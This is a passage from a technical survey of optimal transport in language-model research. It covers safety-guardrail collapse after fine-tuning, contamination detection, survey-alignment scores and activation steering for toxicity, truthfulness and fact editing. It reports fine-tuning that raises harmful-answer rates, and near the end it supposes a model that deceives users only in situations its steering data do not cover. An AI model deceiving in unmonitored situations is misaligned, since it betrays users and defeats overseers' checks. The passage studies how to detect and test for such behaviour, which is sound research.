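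where $\mathrm{OT}$ is the transport cost and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The paper reports safer models that remain competitive on their new tasks. But a developer can choose the safer half of a dataset without knowing how much damage that half will do.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, come closer to testing whether similarity predicts a model's behavior, though they use average cosine similarity instead of transport. They safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the examples most similar to the later fine-tuning data, the least similar, or a random selection. They then fine-tuned each version and measured how often it gave harmful answers.

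| Safety examples | Fine-tuning data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Ordinary instructions | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 1,000 | Ordinary instructions | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| 5,000 | 100 harmful examples | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% |

High similarity usually went with weaker safety, but in the second row the random selection did worst, and in the third row the least similar examples did. The general trend means that a small distance between safety data and fine-tuning data isn't automatically reassuring. This doesn't contradict the Lipschitz bound, because the bound assumes a fixed model and fine-tuning changes the model.

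How harmful the data looks is also a poor guide to how fine-tuning on it will affect safety. With the full set of safety examples, fine-tuning on 100 explicitly harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 3% to 64%. Fine-tuning on 100 list-style questions from an ordinary dataset raised it to 70%.

Like the rare failures discussed earlier, a few damaging examples barely affect a transport distance. If a developer adds 100 examples to a dataset of 52,000 and all embeddings have length 1, its $W_1$ distance to any other dataset changes by less than 0.004, though the model trained on it could change much more.

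To test transport directly, researchers could fine-tune copies of a model on several dozen datasets and check whether each dataset's transport distance from the safety data predicts how much safety the model loses. They should compare transport's predictions with those from average cosine similarity and the difference of means. They could also measure the distance between evaluation sets and deployment data, and check whether closer sets give more accurate estimates of the failure rate in use. The experiments above don't establish that transport would pass either test. Until it does, a small distance is not good evidence that evaluation results will hold in deployment.

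### Why a subset can look far away

The transport distance between two datasets can be above zero even if one contains the other, as Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) show in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*. They try to reconstruct a model's fine-tuning data from its weights before and after fine-tuning. Their method searches public texts for examples whose gradients point from the old weights to the new ones, and they measure its success using transport between sentence embeddings.

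To check this measure, researchers gradually replaced 1,000 recovered texts with texts from the larger, true dataset. Once all 1,000 had been replaced, every word in the smaller set also appeared in the larger one, so vocabulary overlap was 100%, but the transport distance was still 0.685.

The gap comes from the marginals. Suppose the true dataset has 10,000 texts, the size Morris and colleagues use for fine-tuning. Each text in the subset has a mass of 1/1,000 there but only 1/10,000 in the full dataset, so 90% of the mass has to move to texts outside the subset. A distance of 0.685 means this mass travels about 0.76 on average.

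The distance can also fail to show which data are useful. When Morris and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on texts chosen by six methods, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, ranged from 2.3 to 36, but the transport distances for the six selections all lay between 1.329 and 1.331.

Ordinary transport is therefore a bad way to detect contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Suppose a training set of a million texts includes all 500 questions from a test, which make up 0.05% of its mass. If the embeddings have length 1, deleting those questions would change $W_1$ between the training set and the test by at most 0.001, so the distance is almost the same with or without contamination.

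Fixing only the test set's marginal, as TSDS does for its target examples, solves this problem. Each test question then goes to its nearest training text, and an exact copy has a distance of zero. But this is again a nearest-neighbour search, and the list of matches is more useful than their average distance. If 25 of the 500 questions are copies, the average may look normal even though the list shows all 25. A developer should still read the close matches, because embeddings can place a question near a text that differs in a crucial number or negation.

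### Comparing survey answers

Transport is a much better fit for surveys with ordered options. The answers lie on a line, there are only a few options, and the researcher wants to compare the share of people who choose each one. As in the first section, $W_1$ is the area between the two cumulative curves. When the options are one unit apart, it is the sum of the absolute gaps between the two shares of answers at or below each option. If 20% of answers move from one option to the next, $W_1$ is 0.2, and if they move three options away, it is 0.6, while total variation is 0.2 in both cases.

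In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used this distance to compare nine language models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 survey questions. They numbered each question's options from 1 to $N$ and gave each model a score of $1 - W_1/(N-1)$. On most topics, the models agreed with the US public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. Training on human feedback tended to make the match worse, and one model gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

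The numbering assumes that every step is equally large. Santurkar and colleagues also remove refusals before computing the score and compare refusals separately. A model that refuses 90% of the time could therefore get a perfect score from the 10% it answers.

A model can also score high without using any information about the question. Suppose half of people choose the first of four options and half choose the last. A model that gives all four options equal probability has a $W_1$ of 0.5 and a score of 0.83. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) includes this uniform guess as a baseline. It tests models on 59 economics questions, both by having them answer as individual people and by asking them to estimate the share of people choosing each option. The table gives average distances from the human answers.

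| Method | $W_1$ | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.582 | 0.271 |
| Olmo 32B before chat training, answering as people | 0.443 | 0.274 |
| Olmo 32B after chat training, answering as people | 0.643 | 0.427 |
| Olmo 32B after chat training, estimating shares | 0.347 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, estimating shares | 0.267 | 0.142 |

In the second row, the model beats the uniform guess on $W_1$ but not on total variation. Across all the models without chat training, the model beat the uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons on $W_1$ but in only 11 on total variation. These models often put probability near the right options without getting the exact shares right. Whether that counts as success depends on the use, so researchers should report both measures. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both $W_1$ and a measure that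 ignores order, along with their average.

A single distance also doesn't show what kind of error a model made. In one example from *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), 37% of a group of people chose 10 on a ten-point scale, while the model put 90% of its probability on 5. A model can get the average right and still miss the spread of opinion. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) therefore separates errors in the average from errors in the spread.

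*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) points out that a distance is hard to interpret without a baseline. The distance between two halves of the human data provides one. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) found that this distance was 0.05 on one psychological scale and 0.03 on another, while the models' average distances from people were 0.19 and 0.07. On the first scale, however, the middle 95% of model set-ups had distances ranging from 0.04 to 0.36, so a researcher could make the same kind of simulation look very good or very bad by choosing the set-up.

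A model can match the distribution of people's answers to every question perfectly and still represent them poorly, because it could combine answers in ways that few real people do, such as pairing strong support for a policy with strong opposition to its main aim. Santurkar and colleagues also warn against treating their score as a target, because some groups hold views, such as racist ones, that a developer wouldn't want a model to copy.

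## Can transport edit a model's internal representations?

Developers can also use transport for activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it generates text but leaves its weights unchanged. A developer who wants less toxic output collects toxic and harmless comments, runs both sets through the model and records the activations. During generation, the developer edits each new activation to be more like those from the harmless set.

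The standard edit adds the difference of means, multiplied by a number called the strength. As the first section showed, transport can improve on this edit only if the two sets differ in spread or shape. Suppose that on one coordinate the toxic activations have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the harmless ones have mean 5 and standard deviation 2. Between Gaussians, the transport map is

$$T(x) = 5 + 2(x - 2),$$

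which sends 3 to 7. An activation one standard deviation above the source mean lands one standard deviation above the target mean. Adding the difference of means sends 3 to 6. The shifted activations have the right average but only half the target's spread.

### One coordinate at a time

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, fit a map of this kind to every coordinate separately. Their method, Activation Transport (AcT), works as follows:

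1. Average each text's activations over its tokens, which gives one value per text for each coordinate.
2. Sort the source values $a$ and the target values $b$, and pair them by rank.
3. Fit a line $\omega a + \beta$ to the pairs by least squares.
4. Apply the maps at the first layer, recompute the activations at the next layer, and fit the maps there.

The least-squares slope is $\omega = \sum \tilde a \tilde b / \sum \tilde a^2$, where $\tilde a$ and $\tilde b$ are the sorted values minus their means. Rodríguez and colleagues write $\tilde b^2$ in the denominator. In the example, that would give a slope of 0.5 instead of 2 and narrow the distribution instead of widening it. The code probably uses the correct formula.

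AcT fits one dimension at a time, so a few hundred texts are enough for a rough fit. When removing a behaviour, it edits only values within the range of the source data, because the fitted line is less reliable outside that range.

The table compares AcT with a version that fixes the slope at 1, which amounts to adding the difference of means at every layer. Toxicity is the share of the model's continuations that are toxic, measured on 1,000 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts. TruthfulQA tests whether a model assigns the highest probability to the true answer on questions that invite common misconceptions.

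| Model | Edit | Toxic continuations | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 4.17% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 2B | Mean shift | 0.54% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 2B | AcT | 0.56% | 26.0% |
| Llama 8B | None | 5.80% | 25.5% |
| Llama 8B | Mean shift | 1.38% | 32.9% |
| Llama 8B | AcT | 1.35% | 33.2% |

Steering clearly reduced toxicity, but matching the spread made no measurable difference. On TruthfulQA, matching the spread added 0.9 points for Gemma and 0.3 for Llama, though the Llama gain was smaller than the variation between runs. After steering, both models still preferred a false answer on about two thirds of the questions or more. The toxicity edit also lowered Gemma's accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, from 53.1% to 51.3% with AcT and 51.6% with the mean shift.

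Matching the spread made the strength easier to choose. When Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma to write about a given topic, AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, which is full transport. The mean shift worked best at about 2.5, which a developer would have to find by trial and error.

AcT fits its maps one layer at a time, so it can't adjust an early map to help a later one. *LinEAS* (2025) trains the maps at all layers together to reduce the Wasserstein distances between steered and target activations. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) extends this method by learning how strongly to steer each activation. With the Wasserstein loss alone, it learned a strength near 1 for every activation, which reproduces LinEAS. Because that loss doesn't discourage unnecessary changes, the method also needs a penalty for altering activations that were already fine.

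### Giving some examples more weight

AcT and LinEAS weight every text equally, even though some texts express a concept much better than others. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) change these weights in *Steering by Influence*. They write prompts with two possible endings, one that contains the concept (a giraffe, for example) and one that doesn't (a cloud). They then estimate how much a little extra training on each text in the dataset would raise the model's preference for the ending with the concept. Texts with higher estimates get more weight, and the weights can differ from layer to layer.

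The weights replace one of the two marginals in the transport problem. Suppose the source values 1, 2, 3 and 4 have equal mass, while the target values 10 and 20 have masses of 3/4 and 1/4. Sorted matching sends 1, 2 and 3 to 10, and 4 to 20. AcT or LinEAS then fits its map to these pairs. To suppress toxicity, Dixon and colleagues weight the source texts instead, since those contain the concept.

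The table shows their main toxicity test, with 2,000 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments for fitting. A language model judged the output.

| Edit | Gemma 2B, toxic | Gemma 2B, MMLU | Llama 3B, toxic | Llama 3B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 55.0% | 26.8% | 56.2% |
| AcT | 8.3% | 52.4% | 25.7% | 51.7% |
| AcT, weighted | 3.1% | 43.8% | 17.7% | 27.6% |
| LinEAS | 9.5% | 52.0% | 10.1% | 55.4% |
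| LinEAS, weighted | 1.8% | 52.0% | 5.2% | 55.4% |

Weighting lowered toxicity in all four comparisons. But with AcT, it reduced Llama's MMLU accuracy far too much, to only slightly better than guessing. Weighted LinEAS looks much better because it kept the same MMLU accuracy as ordinary LinEAS. However, ordinary AcT produced less toxicity with Gemma on RealToxicityPrompts, where the judge labeled 1.6% of continuations toxic, compared with 3.4% for weighted LinEAS.

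The choice of judge can also change the conclusion. In the main test, AcT reduced Llama's toxicity by only 4% according to the language model, but by 54% according to a classifier trained to detect toxic text.

More data didn't help much with truthfulness. Increasing the number of true and false answer pairs from 32 to 1,024 raised AcT's TruthfulQA score from 24.5% to 25.6% on Gemma and from 27.4% to 28.4% on Llama. With 817 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Weighted AcT's score fell with the same increase in data, from 27.8% to 25.5% on Gemma and from 30.1% to 26.4% on Llama.

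Dixon and colleagues leave comparisons with other ways to weight the texts to future work. One useful control would be to shuffle the weights among the texts. If the shuffled weights worked as well, the improvement would come from concentrating on fewer texts rather than from choosing the right ones.

### What separate coordinates miss

As with the fairness repairs, matching each coordinate separately can miss how the coordinates vary together. Suppose one coordinate measures how risky a request is and another measures how cautious the answer is. Each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both the unwanted and the wanted set. Caution falls as risk rises in the unwanted set (correlation −0.9) but rises with risk in the wanted set (correlation 0.9). The developer cares about this difference, but AcT and the difference of means both leave every activation unchanged because each coordinate already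 has the right distribution.

If both sets are Gaussian, the full affine map from the first section corrects the correlation, though perhaps not in the way the developer wants. For example, an activation with risk 1 and caution −1 represents a careless answer to a risky request. The map sends it to risk 0.23 and caution −0.23. The answer is still slightly careless, and the later layers now receive a much lower risk value for the request. The map changes both coordinates because this gives a smaller squared distance than changing caution alone.

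A cost function that very heavily penalized changes to the risk coordinate would help, because the optimal map would then leave risk at 1 and raise caution to 0.8. The steered activations would have the same distribution under either cost function, so the developer can't tell which edit the model received by checking that the distributions match.

### Editing facts with a full affine map

Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, use the full affine map to change individual facts, such as who the US president is:

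1. Collect about 100 paraphrases of an unfinished sentence, such as "The US president is".
2. Record the model's activation at the last token in the last layer. These activations form the source.
3. Run the paraphrases again after an instruction that makes the model give the new answer. These activations form the target.
4. Compute the Gaussian map from the source to the target.
5. Apply the map only to prompts whose embeddings lie close enough to the centre of the paraphrases.

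With so few examples, the covariance matrices aren't invertible, so SAKE adds a small constant to the variance in every direction. In directions where neither set varies, both variances equal this constant, and the map leaves the scale unchanged. The map can therefore match correlations only in the directions the examples cover.

Scialanga and colleagues compared SAKE with a mean shift and with ROME, which edits the model's weights. The table shows results on 2,000 edits. The last column measures whether the model kept its original behaviour on unrelated prompts. It has no values for the mean shift because this behaviour depends mainly on step 5, which SAKE and the mean shift share.

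| Model | Method | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100% | 74% | 83% |
| GPT-2 XL | Mean shift | 85% | 35% | – |
| GPT-2 XL | SAKE | 97% | 85% | 85% |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 100% | 68% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B | Mean shift | 91% | 41% | – |
| Llama 2 7B | SAKE | 98% | 82% | 86% |

SAKE beat the mean shift by more than 40 points on paraphrases, by far the largest advantage for transport over a mean shift in this section. SAKE also kept the new fact in 92% to 99% of cases when a later prompt cast doubt on it.

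This may be because every paraphrase should end with the same answer, so the target activations probably lie close together. The affine map can reduce the source's variation to match the target's, while a mean shift preserves all of it. But if the target activations vary that little, the developer could replace every activation with their average, which requires no covariance and no transport. Scialanga and colleagues don't report this control.

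Replacing every activation with one average wouldn't work for facts that follow from the edit, because these have different answers. For example, if the president changes, the answer to "Who is the president's son?" changes too. On one test of such questions, SAKE scored 50% on GPT-2 XL and the mean shift scored 48%, but on Llama SAKE scored 44% and the mean shift scored 21%. So matching the covariance seems to help in some cases where a single replacement couldn't.

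Deciding when to apply the edit is also difficult. On prompts about a different property of the same subject, SAKE left the answer unchanged only 57% to 58% of the time.

### Transport between clusters

A single affine map treats each set as one cloud, but toxic comments include insults, threats and slurs, which may have quite different activations. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, divide the activations of each set into clusters. Their method, CHaRS, has three steps:

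1. Solve an entropic transport problem between the source and target clusters, using the squared distance between cluster means as the cost.
2. Give each source cluster a displacement, from its own mean to the average of the target means that the plan sends it to.
3. Move each new activation by a weighted average of these displacements, with more weight on nearby clusters.

Compared with AcT, CHaRS lowered the share of toxic continuations from 0.67% to 0.53% on Gemma 2B, from 1.93% to 1.23% on Llama 8B, and from 1.80% to 1.03% on Qwen 7B. The Gemma difference is only one or two continuations per 1,000 prompts. Abdullaev and colleagues conclude that CHaRS doesn't reduce general ability, but perplexity on Wikipedia text was slightly higher than with AcT on all three models, and MMLU accuracy was slightly lower. They also tried giving each cluster its own spread along each coordinate, which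 didn't improve the results.

These experiments don't include the simplest alternative, a mean shift. CHaRS with one cluster per set is exactly a mean shift, so it is important to know what the extra clusters add.

### Why the plan can cancel out

Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, proves that the answer can be nothing at all. Let $a_i$ be the share of source activations in cluster $i$, and let $s_i$ be their mean. Let $b_j$ and $t_j$ be the share and the mean for target cluster $j$. If the plan sends mass $P_{ij}$ from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$, the displacement of cluster $i$ is

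$$D_i = \frac{1}{a_i}\sum_j P_{ij}\, t_j - s_i.$$

Multiply each displacement by the size of its cluster and add them up:

$$\sum_i a_i D_i = \sum_j \Big(\sum_i P_{ij}\Big) t_j - \sum_i a_i s_i = \sum_j b_j t_j - \sum_i a_i s_i = m_T - m_S.$$

The second equality holds because column $j$ of any valid plan adds up to $b_j$. The third holds because the size-weighted average of the cluster means is the overall mean, $m_T$ for the target and $m_S$ for the source. The result is the difference of means. The proof doesn't use the cost function, so the identity holds for the best plan, the worst plan and every entropic plan.

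For example, suppose 75% of the source is at 0 and 25% at 4, while 75% of the target is at 6 and 25% at 14. The difference of means is $8 - 1 = 7$. The optimal plan under squared distance sends 0 to 6 and 4 to 14. The displacements are 6 and 10, and their weighted average is $0.75 \times 6 + 0.25 \times 10 = 7$. A suboptimal plan sends the mass at 4 to 6 and splits the mass at 0 between the two targets. The mass at 0 moves about 8.67 on average and the mass at 4 moves 2, but the weighted average is still 7.

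CHaRS moves an activation $x$ by $\sum_i w_i(x) D_i$, where the weights $w_i(x)$ add up to 1. Subtracting the identity gives

$$\text{push on } x - (m_T - m_S) = \sum_i \big(w_i(x) - a_i\big) D_i.$$

If the weights equal the cluster sizes, every activation moves by the difference of means. The plan matters only to the extent that the weights differ from those sizes.

In the released CHaRS code for toxicity, the clusters have little effect on how the map shifts each token's activation. The code forms four clusters from the average activations of whole texts but applies the map to single tokens. The cluster means lie close together and far from most tokens, so a token is nearly the same distance from all four. Makarov found that the average shift differed from the difference of means by only 0.7% to 2.7%.

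The output was similar too. Makarov ran CHaRS and a mean shift at every layer of Gemma 2B and Granite 2B, at two strengths, and compared toxicity and perplexity. In all eight equivalence tests, the difference between the methods was reliably smaller than a margin fixed in advance, which was 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. Makarov fitted each method only once and didn't test the Llama and Qwen models on which the CHaRS paper had reported its largest improvements.

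### When clusters do make a difference

The identity also suggests how to build a clustered map that differs from a mean shift. Makarov fitted one to individual tokens, about 30,000 from 2,000 toxic comments and about 30,000 from 2,000 harmless ones. This selective map has 32 clusters, a plan close to the unregularised optimum, and weights that strongly favour the nearest clusters.

A second map, used as a control, has the same clusters and the same plan but ignores cluster sizes when weighting the displacements. It also weights near and distant clusters almost equally, so it moves almost every activation by the same vector. That vector is a little longer than the difference of means and points in a slightly different direction.

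The table shows how much toxicity each map left on 3,000 prompts, compared with a mean shift of the same strength at the same layer. A strength of 3 adds three times the difference of means.

| Map | Gemma, strength 2 | Gemma, strength 3 | Granite, strength 2 | Granite, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS code settings | +5% | +2% | +1% | +1% |
| Selective map | −16% | −39% | −29% | −61% |
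| Nearly constant map | −22% | −30% | −14% | −29% |

The differences in the first row could be due to chance. Across three random starts of the clustering algorithm, the selective map at strength 3 left 37% to 39% less toxicity than the mean shift on Gemma and 51% to 61% less on Granite. The mean shift had already removed 76% to 85% of the toxicity, so these percentages apply to the small amount that remained. The number of toxic continuations fell from 50 to 26 out of 3,000 on Gemma, and from 128 to 30 on Granite.

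In the last row, a single, slightly better vector also left about 30% less toxicity than the difference of means, so it's hard to credit this improvement to treating activations differently. The selective map beat the nearly constant one on Granite but not significantly on Gemma. Makarov also didn't test a random plan between the same clusters, or a rule that sends each toxic cluster to the nearest harmless one. Without those controls, we can't attribute the improvement to the optimal plan.

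#### Fluency and the choice of classifier

Strong steering makes text less fluent. At strength 3, the mean shift raised median perplexity by 33% on Gemma and 36% on Granite. The selective map raised it further at the same strength, mostly on Granite, where its perplexity was 17% higher than the mean shift's. But the mean shift needs a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite to remove as much toxicity as the selective map does at strength 3. At equal toxicity, the selective map's perplexity was 7% lower on Gemma and 12.5% lower on Granite. Every map at strength 3 also raised perplexity on harmless prompts, by 23% to 37%.

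The main toxicity classifier was trained on the same collection of comments that Makarov used to fit the maps, so the maps may remove exactly what this classifier detects. Two classifiers trained on other data confirmed the selective map's advantage on Granite. On Gemma, an offensive-language classifier confirmed it only at strength 3, with a reduction of just 9%. The reductions on Gemma measured with a classifier for ToxiGen, a dataset focused on implicit hate, were too uncertain to rule out chance.

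Broken text can also score well. When Makarov raised the entropic term to the value in the CHaRS code, the selective map produced repeated fragments at strength 3. On Granite at strength 2, this map left 36% less toxicity than the version with a sharper plan, but its text was more repetitive. This is probably because the blurred plan sends every toxic cluster towards nearly the same point, so the edit also removes much of what distinguishes one kind of word from another. Perplexity can miss this problem because a loop of short words is easy to predict, so developers should measure repetition as well.

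The selective map kept its advantage when the model's weights were compressed to eight or four bits, which many developers do to save memory. A map fitted to the uncompressed model worked about as well on the four-bit version as a new map fitted to that version.

### Does the model know or intend anything different?

Steering can change what a model writes without changing what it has learned. SAKE is the clearest example because it edits the representation at the last layer, just before the model chooses the next word. The weights and earlier layers still encode the old fact. SAKE also doesn't handle reversed questions. An edit that makes the model name a new president won't necessarily make it answer correctly when asked which office that person holds.

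The toxicity edits may act largely on vocabulary. In Makarov's selective map, the clusters with the longest displacements mostly contained profanity, slurs and garbled strings, while many of the largest clusters contained common words such as "the". Such a map might barely affect a threat written in polite language.

Editing for truthfulness has a similar problem. In these experiments, the source is a set of questions with false answers and the target is a set with true ones. Moving activations from the source to the target can raise the probability of true answers to similar questions. But a false answer may come from ignorance or from a decision to deceive, and the two sets don't distinguish these causes. If a model deceives users only in situations that the fitting texts don't cover, its activations can match the target perfectly on those texts while it still deceives users in those situations.

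A developer who wants to change more than the model's wording should test the steered model on tasks that the fitting data didn't include. For an edited fact, these could be reversed questions and problems that use the fact without mentioning it. For honesty, they could be tasks where the model can demonstrably give the correct answer but has an incentive to hide it.
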